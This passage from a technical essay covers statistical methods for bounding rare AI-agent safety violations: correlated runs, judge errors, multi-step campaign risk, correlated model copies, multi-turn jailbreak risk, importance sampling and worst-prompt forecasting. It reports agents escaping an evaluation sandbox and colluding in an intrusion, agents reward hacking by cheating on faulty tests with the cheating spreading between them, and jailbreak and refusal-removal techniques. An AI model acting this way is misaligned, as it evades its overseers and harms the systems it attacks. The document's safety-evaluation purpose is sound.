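In Milletarì and Kundu's simulated example, with 20 runs on each of 20 tasks, the correct standard error was 7.3 percentage points, but treating all 400 runs as independent gave 2.5. The same mistake is easy to make with large benchmarks. *ShellBench* (2026), which tests agents on everyday tasks, reports that 14,430 of 84,600 attempts, or 17.1%, failed at least one safety criterion. Treating these attempts as independent would give a margin of error of only a quarter of a percentage point. But agents failed a criterion about a freight payment in 40% of 846 attempts and one about a school pickup in 76%, so a different selection of tasks could have produced a very different average.

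*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* found high correlations for agents, from 0.304 to 0.774 on GAIA, a set of questions that require tools and several steps. These values are for correct answers, and correlations for rare violations can be much lower. If the office agent's violation probability is 0.5% on every clean-up request and zero on everything else, its correlation is only about 0.0045, and 3,000 runs on 30 random requests give as much information as about 2,100 independent runs. An agent that commits a violation on every run of 1% of requests and never on the rest has a correlation of 1, so its 3,000 runs count as only 30. A clean test cannot show which kind of agent was tested, because the correlation cannot be estimated without violations.

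Milletarì and Kundu leave the division of a test budget to future work, but their formula already gives the best division for estimating the average rate. If new tasks cost nothing extra, it is again best to run as many tasks as possible once each. If writing a task costs c times as much as one run, the variance is lowest with about √(c × (1 − ρ)/ρ) runs per task, where ρ is the correlation. For c = 20, that is about 7 runs per task at a correlation of 0.3 and 66 at 0.0045.

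A claim about every task requires enough clean runs of each one. To show that p is below 0.1% on each of 30 tasks, testers need 2,995 clean runs per task, or 89,850 in total. More runs also strengthen a claim about only the tested tasks, but they don't help if those tasks are unlike the ones the agent will receive.

### Mistakes by the judge

If the judge misses a share m of violations and raises a false alarm on a share f of clean runs, it will flag a run with probability

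p × (1 − m) + (1 − p) × f

If the judge misses one violation in five, 2,995 runs without a flag support a limit of 0.125%, not 0.1%. Supporting the 0.1% limit takes 3,744 runs. This correction assumes that the testers know the judge's miss rate, m, which they can estimate by planting known violations in recorded runs. If the judge catches all of 50 planted violations, the formula for clean tests gives an upper limit of 5.8% on m, provided that real violations are as easy to recognise as planted ones.

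False alarms matter more when violations are rare, because nearly all runs are clean. Suppose the judge misses one violation in five and raises a false alarm on 0.5% of clean runs. In 10,000 runs, the office agent commits about five violations. The judge flags four of them, along with 50 clean runs. The flagged rate of 0.54% is more than ten times the true rate. Even a judge with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would have a 95% chance of flagging at least one of 2,995 runs by an agent that never broke the rule.

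People can sort out false alarms by reading the 54 flagged runs. Finding the one missed violation would mean reading the other 9,946.

Younes and Simmons adapted Wald's test for judges whose error rates have known upper limits. Their version assumes the worst errors within those limits, so it needs more runs. Sometimes no number of runs is enough. If a judge misses up to 20% of violations and has a false alarm rate of up to 0.1%, it could flag an agent with a p of 0.15% in as few as 0.12% of runs, and one with a p of 0.05% in as many as 0.15%. The flagged rate alone cannot tell the two agents apart, so the judge has to become more accurate first.

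### No violation in a whole deployment

As shown earlier, a 99% chance of no violation in N runs requires a per-run violation probability p of at most about 0.01/N. By the rule of three, establishing that limit with 95% confidence takes 3 ÷ (0.01/N), or 300N, clean test runs, which is 300 times the number of runs in the deployment. A deployment of 10,000 runs would need 3 million clean test runs, and one of 10 million would need 3 billion.

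A Bayesian calculation requires fewer clean runs. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) assume no prior knowledge of a program's failure rate. After a failure-free test of length t₀, the probability that the program runs for a further period t without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). A test as long as the deployment therefore gives only a 50% chance of no failure, and a 99% chance over N runs requires 99N clean runs. This is lower than 300N because the probability averages over all possible values of p, whereas 300N clean runs give 95% confidence that p itself is low enough.

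Two methods can sometimes reduce the number of ordinary test runs needed. Importance sampling makes rare violations more common in the test and corrects for this afterwards. Milestone tests, as in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), check the stages of a task separately. Both methods rely on assumptions that the clean runs do not test.

### Evidence other than testing

Littlewood and Strigini were writing about aircraft, where regulators required fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years. By their formula, someone with no other evidence would have to watch the system run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without a failure before giving it an even chance of running another billion hours without one.

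Finding and fixing faults doesn't avoid the problem, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In data from one command and control system, reaching an average of 289 time units between failures took 22 times that long in testing, and reaching 1,054 took 70 times that long. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so confidence in the repaired program requires another long period without failures.

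Engineers have evidence about a system beyond its test results, but Littlewood and Strigini argue that each kind has limits. If a development method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, then with no prior knowledge of the method, the chance that it succeeds again is 11/12, far from the required certainty. Two programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so we can't simply multiply their failure probabilities. A proof covers a formal description of the system, which may differ from the system itself. Combining these kinds of evidence with testing supports a stronger claim, but they think it is still too weak for the most demanding requirements. They suggest designing the software's surroundings so that it doesn't need to be that reliable. British nuclear guidelines, for example, did not allow safety-critical software to be assigned a failure probability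 below 1 in 10,000, whatever the evidence.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the argument after twenty years. They rejected the common belief that they had set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. They wrote that faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but that this shifted the doubt to whether the test environment and the judge were correct. They also put more weight on the "probability of perfection", the probability that a system has no fault of the relevant kind. Proofs and careful design support a claim of perfection more directly than they support a claim of any particular small failure rate.

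Suppose a review of the permission check on the office agent's delete command leaves the company 90% sure that unconfirmed deletions are impossible, and 1,000 test runs are then clean. If the company had spread the remaining 10% of its belief evenly over all values of p from 0 to 1, the clean runs have ruled out nearly all of those values, and the next million runs will all be clean with probability 99.99%. If it had put that 10% on a p of 1 in 10,000, the clean runs have barely reduced that belief, and the probability of a clean million is only 91%. A company that relied on testing alone, and began with all its belief spread evenly over the values of p, would need about 10 million clean runs to reach even 91%.

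So the design argument can replace a great deal of testing, but the result depends on what the company believes p would be if the argument were wrong. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, want experts to state their confidence in a claim as well as the claim itself, because claims about safety are rarely certain. An expert who is 99% sure that p is below 1 in 10,000 hasn't said how high p might be otherwise. In the worst case, there is a 1% chance that the agent violates the rule on every run, which makes the chance of a violation on the next run about 1 in 100. A single clean run would rule out such an agent, but it would take about 30,000 clean runs to give 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 10,000 without relying on the expert.

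## From one run to many steps and many attempts

A campaign is a series of attempts at one goal in which progress may carry over from one attempt to the next. If every attempt started afresh, the (1 − p)^N formula would give the chance of N attempts without a violation. But an agent that finds a password in one attempt may still have it in the next. The risk of a campaign therefore depends on how likely each attempt is to succeed and on what the agent keeps after a failed one.

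### Milestones and resets

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* calculates this risk for harmful tasks with several steps. To leak the company's customer data, for example, the office agent would have to pass four milestones in order: find a password, log in to the backup server, export the customer table and send the file outside the company. "Success" here means succeeding at something harmful. Let k be the number of milestones, p the probability that an attempt at a milestone succeeds, and B the total number of attempts. An agent that passes two milestones and fails at the third has used three attempts.

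Under full reset, any failure sends the agent back to the beginning, for instance because the operator restores the computer and deletes the agent's notes. The agent then finishes only if it succeeds k times in a row. This streak can end at any attempt from k to B, which gives B − k + 1 possible positions. The streak has probability p^k at each position, so the total risk is at most (B − k + 1) × p^k. When p is small and B is much larger than k, the risk is about B p^k, as long as B p^k is also small.

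Under full retention, the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, so a failure only uses up one attempt. The agent finishes if at least k of its B attempts succeed, consecutive or not. There are C(B, k) ways to choose k attempts, and each set of k succeeds with probability p^k. For large B, C(B, k) is close to B^k/k!, so the risk is about **(Bp)^k/k!** while Bp is small.

The table gives the exact risk for four milestones with p = 1%.

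| Attempts | Full reset | Full retention |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 14 million | 1 in 500,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 54 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 99% |

In both columns, the chance of passing all four milestones without a failure is 1 in 100 million. If a tester reports only that figure, readers can't tell a negligible risk from a near certainty.

Many real cases lie between the two extremes. If checkpoints divide the task into *a* stretches, and a failure erases only the progress in the current stretch, the risk is at most C(B − k + a, a) × p^k. With one checkpoint after the second milestone, the risk over 100 attempts is at most 1 in 21,000.

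### What forty failed tests support

The milestone method comes from Phuong and colleagues (2024), who tested Google's Gemini 1.0 models on tasks that could help a model spread to other computers or acquire resources. They started the agent at each milestone from a prepared state in which the earlier milestones were already complete. On one task with four milestones, both models failed all ten unaided runs at every milestone. Phuong and colleagues put the chance of success in one complete trial below 1 in 2,700 and made no claim about a campaign.

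*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* uses the same forty failures to calculate how many attempts an agent could make before its risk of finishing might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. Like the rule of three, the calculation starts with the chance that all forty runs fail. If each run succeeds with probability p, that chance is (1 − p)^40, which drops to 2.5% when p is 8.8%. The four milestones could have different probabilities, but for a given chance of forty failures, the product of the four is largest when they are equal, at about 1 in 16,600.

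Under full reset, the risk over B attempts is at most (B − 3)/16,600, which is no more than 1% for up to 169 attempts. A computer-assisted calculation that also accounts for the attempts used in broken streaks raises the limit to 185. Under full retention, the chance of at least four successes is 0.8% in 10 attempts and 1.2% in 11, so the limit is 10.

More tests help far more under full reset. The table uses the simple formula for full reset, so it shows 169 and not 185.

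| Failed tests per milestone | Attempts allowed, full reset | Attempts allowed, full retention |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 40 | 37,061 | 37 |

Doubling the number of tests roughly halves the upper limit on p. Under full reset, the risk depends on p^4, so the number of allowed attempts grows about fifteenfold. Under full retention, it only about doubles. To keep the risk at or below 1 in 10,000 over a campaign of a million attempts, testers would need about 1,200 clean tests under full reset and 16 million under full retention. A company that can reliably wipe an agent's state after each failure therefore needs far fewer tests.

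Checkpoints also affect which milestones are worth testing. Suppose p is 1%, the first three milestones form one stretch, the fourth stands alone, and the agent has 10,000 attempts. The agent has only about a 1% chance of completing the first stretch, but if it reaches the fourth milestone, it will almost certainly get past it, so clean tests of that milestone add little. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* proves that, as the risk limit becomes very small, the most efficient plan spreads nearly all tests equally over the milestones in stretches that the agent is still unlikely to complete.

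### What milestone tests assume

These limits depend on two assumptions that the tests cannot confirm. First, the agent must pass every milestone in order, with no other route to the goal. Second, the success probabilities measured from prepared states must be at least as high as those in deployment, whatever the agent's history, including its notes, its earlier failures and any help from users.

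Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested the first assumption on multi-step puzzles, most of them from the GAIA benchmark. They compared the success rate over 100 complete runs with an estimate from 100 runs per milestone. When they counted a complete run as successful only if it produced the right intermediate answers in the right order, the true rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% interval for one task. When they judged only the final answer, it fell outside for seven out of ten, and the milestone method consistently underestimated the success rate. The agents had reached the answer by routes that the milestones did not include, even though the researchers had chosen tasks with a strict sequence. For a dangerous task, where only the outcome matters, underestimating the success rate is worse than overestimating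 it.

The second assumption fails if the agent learns from earlier attempts. An agent that reads the error message from its first failed login may do better on its second try. A test that always starts from the same prepared state would then measure only the first attempt.

### Hidden shared causes

The second assumption has to hold after every history, not just on average, because attempts may share a hidden cause. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* gives a counterexample with two milestones, two attempts and full retention. In a share r of campaigns, a hidden condition makes every attempt succeed, and in the rest every attempt fails.

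Suppose an attack has two milestones, and the agent can reach them only at the 1 company in 100 that uses the same default password everywhere. Testers who try each milestone at a new, randomly chosen company will see a success rate, r, of 1% for each. Multiplying the two rates gives r², or 1 in 10,000. The true risk that the agent reaches both milestones at a randomly chosen company is r, or 1 in 100, because the password that gets it through the first is certain to get it through the second.

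Testers who use a single test company are worse off. All forty of their runs fail with probability 99%, so the forty failures are no more informative than one.

The hidden cause can change the probability of success without fully determining the outcome. Milletarì and Kundu describe an agent that succeeds with probability 20% on three-quarters of tasks and 80% on the rest, for an average of 35%. Two runs of the same randomly chosen task both succeed 19% of the time, whereas squaring the average gives 12%.

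Assuming independence can also overstate the risk, as it did with the corrupted log of confirmations. With the default password, the risk is still 1% after 1,000 attempts, whereas independent attempts that each had a 1% chance of success would almost certainly pass both milestones by then.

### Many copies of one model

Copies of one model have the same weights and often the same instructions, so they are likely to fail for the same reasons. The table shows the two extremes for ten copies that each have a 1% chance of a violation.

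| Event | Copies fail independently | Copies always fail together |
|---|---|---|
| At least one copy commits a violation | 9.6% | 1% |
| All ten do | 1 in 10^20 | 1% |

The expected number of violations is 0.1 in both cases. If a single violation does all the damage, as when an agent publishes a secret, shared failure is better than independent failure. It is much worse if the damage grows faster than the number of violations, or if one copy is supposed to catch another's mistakes. Suppose a second copy of the office agent reviews every deletion and, in tests, wrongly approves 1 in 20 unconfirmed ones. If the copies' errors were independent, the violation rate on clean-ups would fall from 1 in 200 to 1 in 4,000. But if both copies misread old removal flags in the same way, the reviewer may approve nearly all of these deletions, leaving the rate close to 1 in 200.

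*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured how often copies of a model make the same mistakes. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B answered questions about common misconceptions, and the correlation between two copies' errors was 0.70, where 1 would mean errors on exactly the same questions. By the design-effect formula from the previous section, ten such copies carry as much information as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.70), or about 1.4, independent ones. Using 40 copies barely changed this. Models from different families had a correlation of 0.40, which makes ten of them equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. These figures may not apply to agents that delete records, because they come from small models answering questions, and the errors correlate partly because some questions are hard for every model.

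Attempts can still fail together when they use different model providers or programming languages. Models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict, according to studies cited in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026). In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), agents wrote versions of the same program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Failures could be compared for 146 pairs of programs in different languages, and in 81 of those pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

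Agents that can communicate can change each other's behaviour. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes an OpenAI evaluation from the summer of 2026 in which about 1,200 agents each worked on a cybersecurity task in a supposedly isolated environment. The agents found they could all reach an internal package registry and used it as a message board. About 700 of them then took part in an intrusion into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A calculation based on 1,200 separate runs would have estimated the chance of such an event very poorly.

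Controlled experiments show how one violation can lead to others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. Telling agents in one added sentence that code passing the visible tests would be accepted raised the number that cheated from 4 of 68 to 30 of 68. That sentence is a shared cause, as in the counterexample, because it makes every copy that receives it riskier at once. Seeing a teammate's accepted cheat had a stronger effect. Of the agents that saw one, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

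In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Cheating spread even when it was caught. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. The results depended heavily on the model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

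Vaid also tested something close to a reset. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When fresh agents took over with only the first agents' written notes, 39% cheated. Clearing the conversation removed most of the effect, though the notes may have carried some of it over.

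### Risk over a conversation

A conversation is also a series of attempts, since each message builds on the earlier ones. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) starts from a lower limit on the probability that a single turn stays safe. If that limit is 95%, the probability that the whole conversation stays safe is at least about 60% over 10 turns (0.95^10) and 36% over 20. Guaranteeing 90% over 20 turns would take about 99.5% per turn.

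This multiplication is valid even if the turns are not independent, as long as the 95% holds from every safe state of the conversation, including states an attacker has carefully prepared. An average of 95% over ordinary conversations would not be enough, for the same reason as in the counterexample. Liu and colleagues' formal guarantee also covers only attackers who make small edits to given messages, such as changing up to five characters, while most real attackers reword their requests completely.

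Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, estimate the risk for a random conversation instead of the worst one. They argue that some conversation will make any model produce catastrophic output, so asking whether one exists does not help to compare models. For each of 68 harmful goals in chemistry, biology and cybercrime, they collected 100 related but less harmful queries and linked those with similar meanings. They then defined four ways of drawing a five-turn conversation:

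- random queries, each with a 20% chance of a jailbreak text in front (a passage meant to get around the model's safety training)
- a path through linked queries
- a path that ends close to the harmful goal
- an adaptive path, which tends to move towards the goal when the model answers and away from it when the model refuses

They sampled 50 conversations for each goal and method, used GPT-4o as the judge, and calculated 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals for the probability of at least one catastrophic answer. The table gives the median interval limits across the 40 cybercrime goals.

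| Model | Random queries with jailbreaks | Adaptive path |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0–7.1% | 0–7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5% | 19.5–46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.6–31.4% | 31.8–60.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5% | 54.3–81.3% |

Fifty conversations without a catastrophic answer give an interval of 0–7.1%, so even for the best result in the table, the true rate could be as high as 1 conversation in 14. The choice of distribution also matters. Jailbreak texts worked better against DeepSeek-R1, while the adaptive path worked better against Claude Sonnet 4 and gpt-oss-120b.

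Each interval applies to all the conversations its method can draw for one goal. For random queries, that is about 9 billion sequences even before counting the jailbreak texts, far more than any fixed list of test conversations. The interval does not apply to other queries or to an attacker who chooses the most effective sequence instead of drawing one at random. The confidence level applies to each interval separately. With 68 goals and four methods, each model has 272 intervals, and on average up to about 14 of them could miss the true value.

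Wang and colleagues also compared their results with simpler tests. For Claude Sonnet 4, the lower limit exceeded the catastrophic rate for single queries by more than five percentage points in 95 of the 160 combinations of cybercrime goal and method. Part of this gap arises because a five-turn conversation has five chances to go wrong. The lower limit exceeded the rate for fixed five-turn conversations by that much in only 16 of the 160 combinations. Single-query tests therefore clearly understate the risk of a conversation, but the evidence that fixed conversations do so is weaker. In a test on one goal, longer conversations generally raised the limits for Claude, DeepSeek and Llama but made little difference for gpt-oss and Mistral.

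### The time to the first violation

We can also set a limit on the risk and calculate how many runs it allows. If runs are independent and p stays constant, the first violation comes after 1/p runs on average, which is 200 runs for the office agent's clean-up requests. But the average is a poor guide to safe use. The chance of at least one violation reaches 10% within about 21 runs and 50% within 139.

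In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) predict a lower limit on this waiting time for each new prompt. If the target is 90%, the first unsafe response should come no earlier than the predicted limit for at least 90% of prompts. But many prompts produce no unsafe response before the testers run out of budget. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive, and Davidov and colleagues borrow their methods.

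The procedure has three steps.

1. Train a model to predict from a prompt's text how long the wait is likely to be.
2. Take a separate set of prompts and decide, before generating anything, how many responses each one gets. Some get none, chosen at random with known probabilities.
3. Count how often an unsafe response came earlier than predicted, giving more weight to prompts that were unlikely to be sampled. Then choose the least cautious predictions that still fail for at most about 10% of prompts.

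The responses to one prompt may depend on each other in any way, so the method can also handle an attacker who adjusts each attempt based on the last answer. However, the prompts must be drawn independently from the same source as future prompts. In a test with 99,442 sentence beginnings and about 30 million responses from a small Llama model, the method came close to its 90% target at every budget. An automatic classifier decided which responses were toxic, so its mistakes affect the result.

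The 90% is an average over prompts, so it guarantees little about rare ones. Davidov and colleagues warn that someone who picks the prompts with the highest predicted limits cannot assume that 90% of those limits are right.

When p rises during a campaign, it also matters how testers divide their runs. Suppose an agent's violation probability is one in a million on its first run, two in a million on its second, and so on, because its notes accumulate. One copy that works through 1,000 runs has about a 39% chance of at least one violation. A hundred fresh copies with 100 runs each have almost the same chance, but they need ten times as many runs in total. Testers who use only these short campaigns would also never test a copy past its hundredth run, when a violation is more likely.

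## Estimating violations too rare to appear in testing

Testers need about 3 million clean runs to support an upper limit of one in a million on the probability of a violation, and even then they can't distinguish a probability of one in 10 million from zero. Several newer methods estimate such probabilities from far fewer runs. Some make violations common in the test and correct for this afterwards, while others measure how close the model comes to a violation and extrapolate. None of these methods guarantees an upper limit, and an estimate may be badly wrong without any sign of it in the test data.

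### Rare outputs and rare prompts

As with agents A and B earlier, an average violation probability of one in a million may come from an output that has that chance on every prompt, or from one prompt in a million that leads to a violation nearly every time.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, stated the general problem, which they call low-probability estimation. Given a model M, a source of inputs D and a yes-or-no property C of the output, the task is to estimate

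Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D,

when this probability is too small for ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton used greedy decoding, so the output depended only on the input and every rare event in their experiments came from a rare prompt. Later researchers also fixed the prompt and estimated the probability of rare outputs.

### Importance sampling

Let P(x) be the probability that the agent produces run x on a given prompt, and let h(x) be 1 if the run contains a violation and 0 if not. The violation probability is p = Σ P(x) h(x), summed over all runs. Now take an altered, less safe version of the agent that produces run x with probability Q(x). Multiplying and dividing by Q(x) changes nothing:

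p = Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × h(x)

The right-hand side is an average over runs of the unsafe version. Testers can therefore draw N runs from that version and calculate

estimate = (1/N) × Σ [P(x_i)/Q(x_i)] × h(x_i).

The ratio P/Q is the run's weight. A violation that is 1,000 times as likely under the unsafe version as under the real agent counts as a thousandth of a violation. The estimate equals p on average, provided the unsafe version can produce every violating run that the real agent can. If both versions face the same database and users, the probabilities of the database's and users' responses cancel, and only the model's token probabilities remain in the weight. The test has to run in a sandbox because the unsafe version actually deletes records.

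Suppose a more careful version of the office agent deletes a record without confirmation in 10 of every million clean-ups. In 2 of those 10, it uses the "delete" command, and in the other 8, it merges two records. Testers can choose between two unsafe versions of the agent. For simplicity, assume all violations of the same type have the same weight.

| Version | Chance of "delete" | Weight | Chance of "merge" | Weight |
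|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real agent | 2 in a million | – | 8 in a million | – |
| Balanced unsafe version | 10% | 0.00002 | 40% | 0.00002 |
| Lopsided unsafe version | 50% | 0.000004 | 0.01% | 0.08 |

A thousand runs of the balanced version contain about 500 violations. The estimated violation rate is then 500 × 0.00002 / 1,000, or 10 in a million, with a standard error of about 3% of that rate. Ordinary sampling would need 100 million runs for the same precision.

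A thousand runs of the lopsided version also contain about 500 violations, but in 90% of tests none of them is a merge, and the estimate is about 2 in a million, five times too low. A test that contains one merge gives an estimate of 82 in a million, eight times too high. The estimates still average 10 in a million, the true rate, but no single test comes close to it.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split this error into two parts. If r is the share of the unsafe version's runs that contain a violation, the variance of the estimate, divided by p², is

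(1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r].

The first term is large if the unsafe version rarely violates the rule. The second is large if that version's mix of violations differs from the real agent's, a difference measured by χ². In the example, χ² is zero for the balanced version and about 3,200 for the lopsided one, whose standard error is therefore 2.5 times p. But testers can't calculate χ² without knowing the real mix. In most tests of the lopsided version, they would see 500 violations with identical small weights and think the estimate was precise. As Yang and colleagues point out, the weights in a sample can't show whether the unsafe version covers violations that the sample missed.

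Long runs make this worse because the weight is a product of one ratio per token. If each ratio is only 1.05, the weight after 200 tokens is about 17,000, and an agent's run can easily be much longer.

### Savings and errors in practice

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to five open models and 313 harmful requests. They first measured how much harmful behavior a test misses when it checks only one answer per request. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests under greedy decoding, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% when sampled 10,000 times per request at temperature 1. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

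The researchers built an unsafe version by partly removing a pattern associated with refusal from the model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. To limit the weights, they could mix the unsafe version's probabilities with the original model's at each token, and they could switch to the original model after the first few tokens. Every ratio after the switch is 1, so a long answer no longer inflates the weight. They chose the settings using a tenth of the requests.

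The method matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The comparison excluded requests that produced no harmful answer in 10,000 ordinary samples, so it provides little evidence of how accurate the method is for rarer events. Some of the published estimates are far smaller, including one of 5 in a trillion, and nobody has checked those against ordinary sampling.

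Yang and colleagues tested much rarer events, with probabilities as low as one in a billion, which they could establish independently. They trained the unsafe version by changing the model's weights, using a signal related to the violation. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data, for example, the signal could be the delete command alone. The signal can also occur in harmless runs, but if some violations lack it, training may make those violations even rarer. For events between one in 10 million and one in a billion in their simplest setting, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even with training included. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2 Small, 95% of repeated estimates were off by a factor of at most about 16, averaged over events rarer than one in 10 million. Those events were simple, defined by the presence of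 particular tokens, and the larger of the two models had only 2.6 billion parameters.

Weighted ensemble sampling avoids the ratio P/Q because it draws every token from the original model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) generate many responses in parallel and pause at fixed points. At each pause, a program groups the unfinished responses by how likely they seem to end in harm. It copies responses in sparse groups, drops some in crowded groups, and adjusts the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. The estimate is correct on average for any grouping, but a poor grouping makes it noisy.

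On one story prompt where the outcome had a probability of about 1 in 80,000, the best grouping needed about half as many samples as ordinary sampling. Random groups needed more than five times as many, and 91% of the tests with random groups returned zero. On the same prompt, Angell and colleagues' method gave estimates whose spread over 40 repeats was more than twice their average. The large reductions in sample count reported for importance sampling therefore don't occur on every task.

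Weighted ensemble samples also remain usable if the company later broadens its definition of a violation. On another story prompt, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity score needed to count as a violation, which raised the true probability more than sixfold. Most versions of the weighted ensemble used the old samples to estimate the new probability to within about 2%. Importance sampling, using an unsafe version of the model tuned to the old definition, gave an estimate that was 58% too low.

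### Logit path extrapolation

Another method uses a less safe version without any weights. Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, worked with Qwen 3 4B and an "abliterated" copy, from which someone had removed the ability to refuse. At each token, they blended the two models' scores (logits):

blended score = α × original score + (1 − α) × abliterated score

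At α = 0 the model is the abliterated copy, and at α = 1 it is the original. They found that harmful compliance becomes gradually rarer as α rises and that, once the compliance rate is below 50%, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line. So they measured the rate where compliance was still common, fitted a line and extended it to α = 1.

For instance, if a model complies 40% of the time at α = 0.5 and 4% at α = 0.7, the rate falls by a factor of ten for every 0.2. The line predicts a rate of about 1 in 790 for the original model. This prediction depends heavily on the smaller rate. If 100 runs at α = 0.7 had happened to contain 2 or 8 harmful answers instead of 4, the prediction would have been 1 in 4,500 or 1 in 140. Pernice and Aranguri used more than two points where they could, which reduces this noise, but extra points don't help if the line bends beyond the last of them.

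They tested the method on the 200 standard harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, running the original model 100,000 times on each for reference. They kept the prompts on which the model never complied in 100 runs and split them by whether it complied at least once in 100,000. A method scored well if it gave higher estimates to the prompts with some compliance than to those with none. Logit path extrapolation scored as well as ordinary sampling with up to 30 times fewer runs.

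This test measures ranking. A method whose estimates were all ten times too low would get the same score, so the factor of 30 is little evidence of how accurate the probabilities are. Logit path extrapolation also beat importance sampling, but that comparison used the abliterated copy as the unsafe version, without the mixing and switching that Angell and colleagues added. The straight line was observed with one model and its copy, and Pernice and Aranguri warn that it may not hold elsewhere.

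### Forecasting the worst prompt

Even an accurate estimate for one prompt may not apply to a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues had a model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. A company therefore needs to know the highest chance of a harmful answer across its future prompts, including untested ones.

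*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) starts from a prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled response shows the unwanted behaviour. Two prompts whose sampled responses were all harmless may still have different probabilities, such as 10^-8 and 10^-4, so testers still have something to measure. Let q(n) be the probability that one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. The highest elicitation probability among n future prompts should be close to q(n), and the task is to predict q(n) from a much smaller test.

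The prediction uses extreme value theory, which describes the largest of many random values. For a wide range of distributions, the largest of many independent draws follows one of three types of curve after rescaling. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type and apply it to the score s = −log(−log p), where p is the probability.

1. Under a Gumbel curve with centre μ and width β, the chance of exceeding s is S(s) = 1 − exp(−ε), where ε = exp(−(s − μ)/β).
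2. For high scores, ε is tiny, and 1 − exp(−ε) is almost equal to ε. So log S(s) is close to −(s − μ)/β, which is a straight line in s. The highest scores of individual prompts follow a line of the same slope.
3. Testers fit this line, log S = a × s + b, to the ten highest scores in the test. For the i-th highest of m scores, S is about i/m.
4. One prompt in n exceeds the score at which S = 1/n. Solving for that score gives s(n) = −(log n + b)/a, and reversing the transformation gives q(n).

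The negative log of the probability q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose testers measure 1,000 requests to the office agent and find that this factor is one half.

| Share of requests at or above this level | Violation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10^-8 | test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10^-4 | test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | forecast |
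| 1 in a million | 32% | forecast |

A single sampled run of each request would almost certainly have shown no violation. But under the forecast, the worst of 100,000 requests will probably lead to a violation in about one run in ten.

The fitted line gives three forecasts. The worst-query risk is q(n). The behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose violation probability is above some threshold, such as the 1 in 100,000 requests that reach 10% in the table. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one violation when each of n prompts runs once, or 1 − Π(1 − p(x_i)). This risk can be high even if no single prompt is likely to cause a violation.

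Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. To save computing, they mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which the model's token probabilities give directly. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict results for up to roughly a thousand times as many. Their baseline fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

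| Forecast | Line through top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
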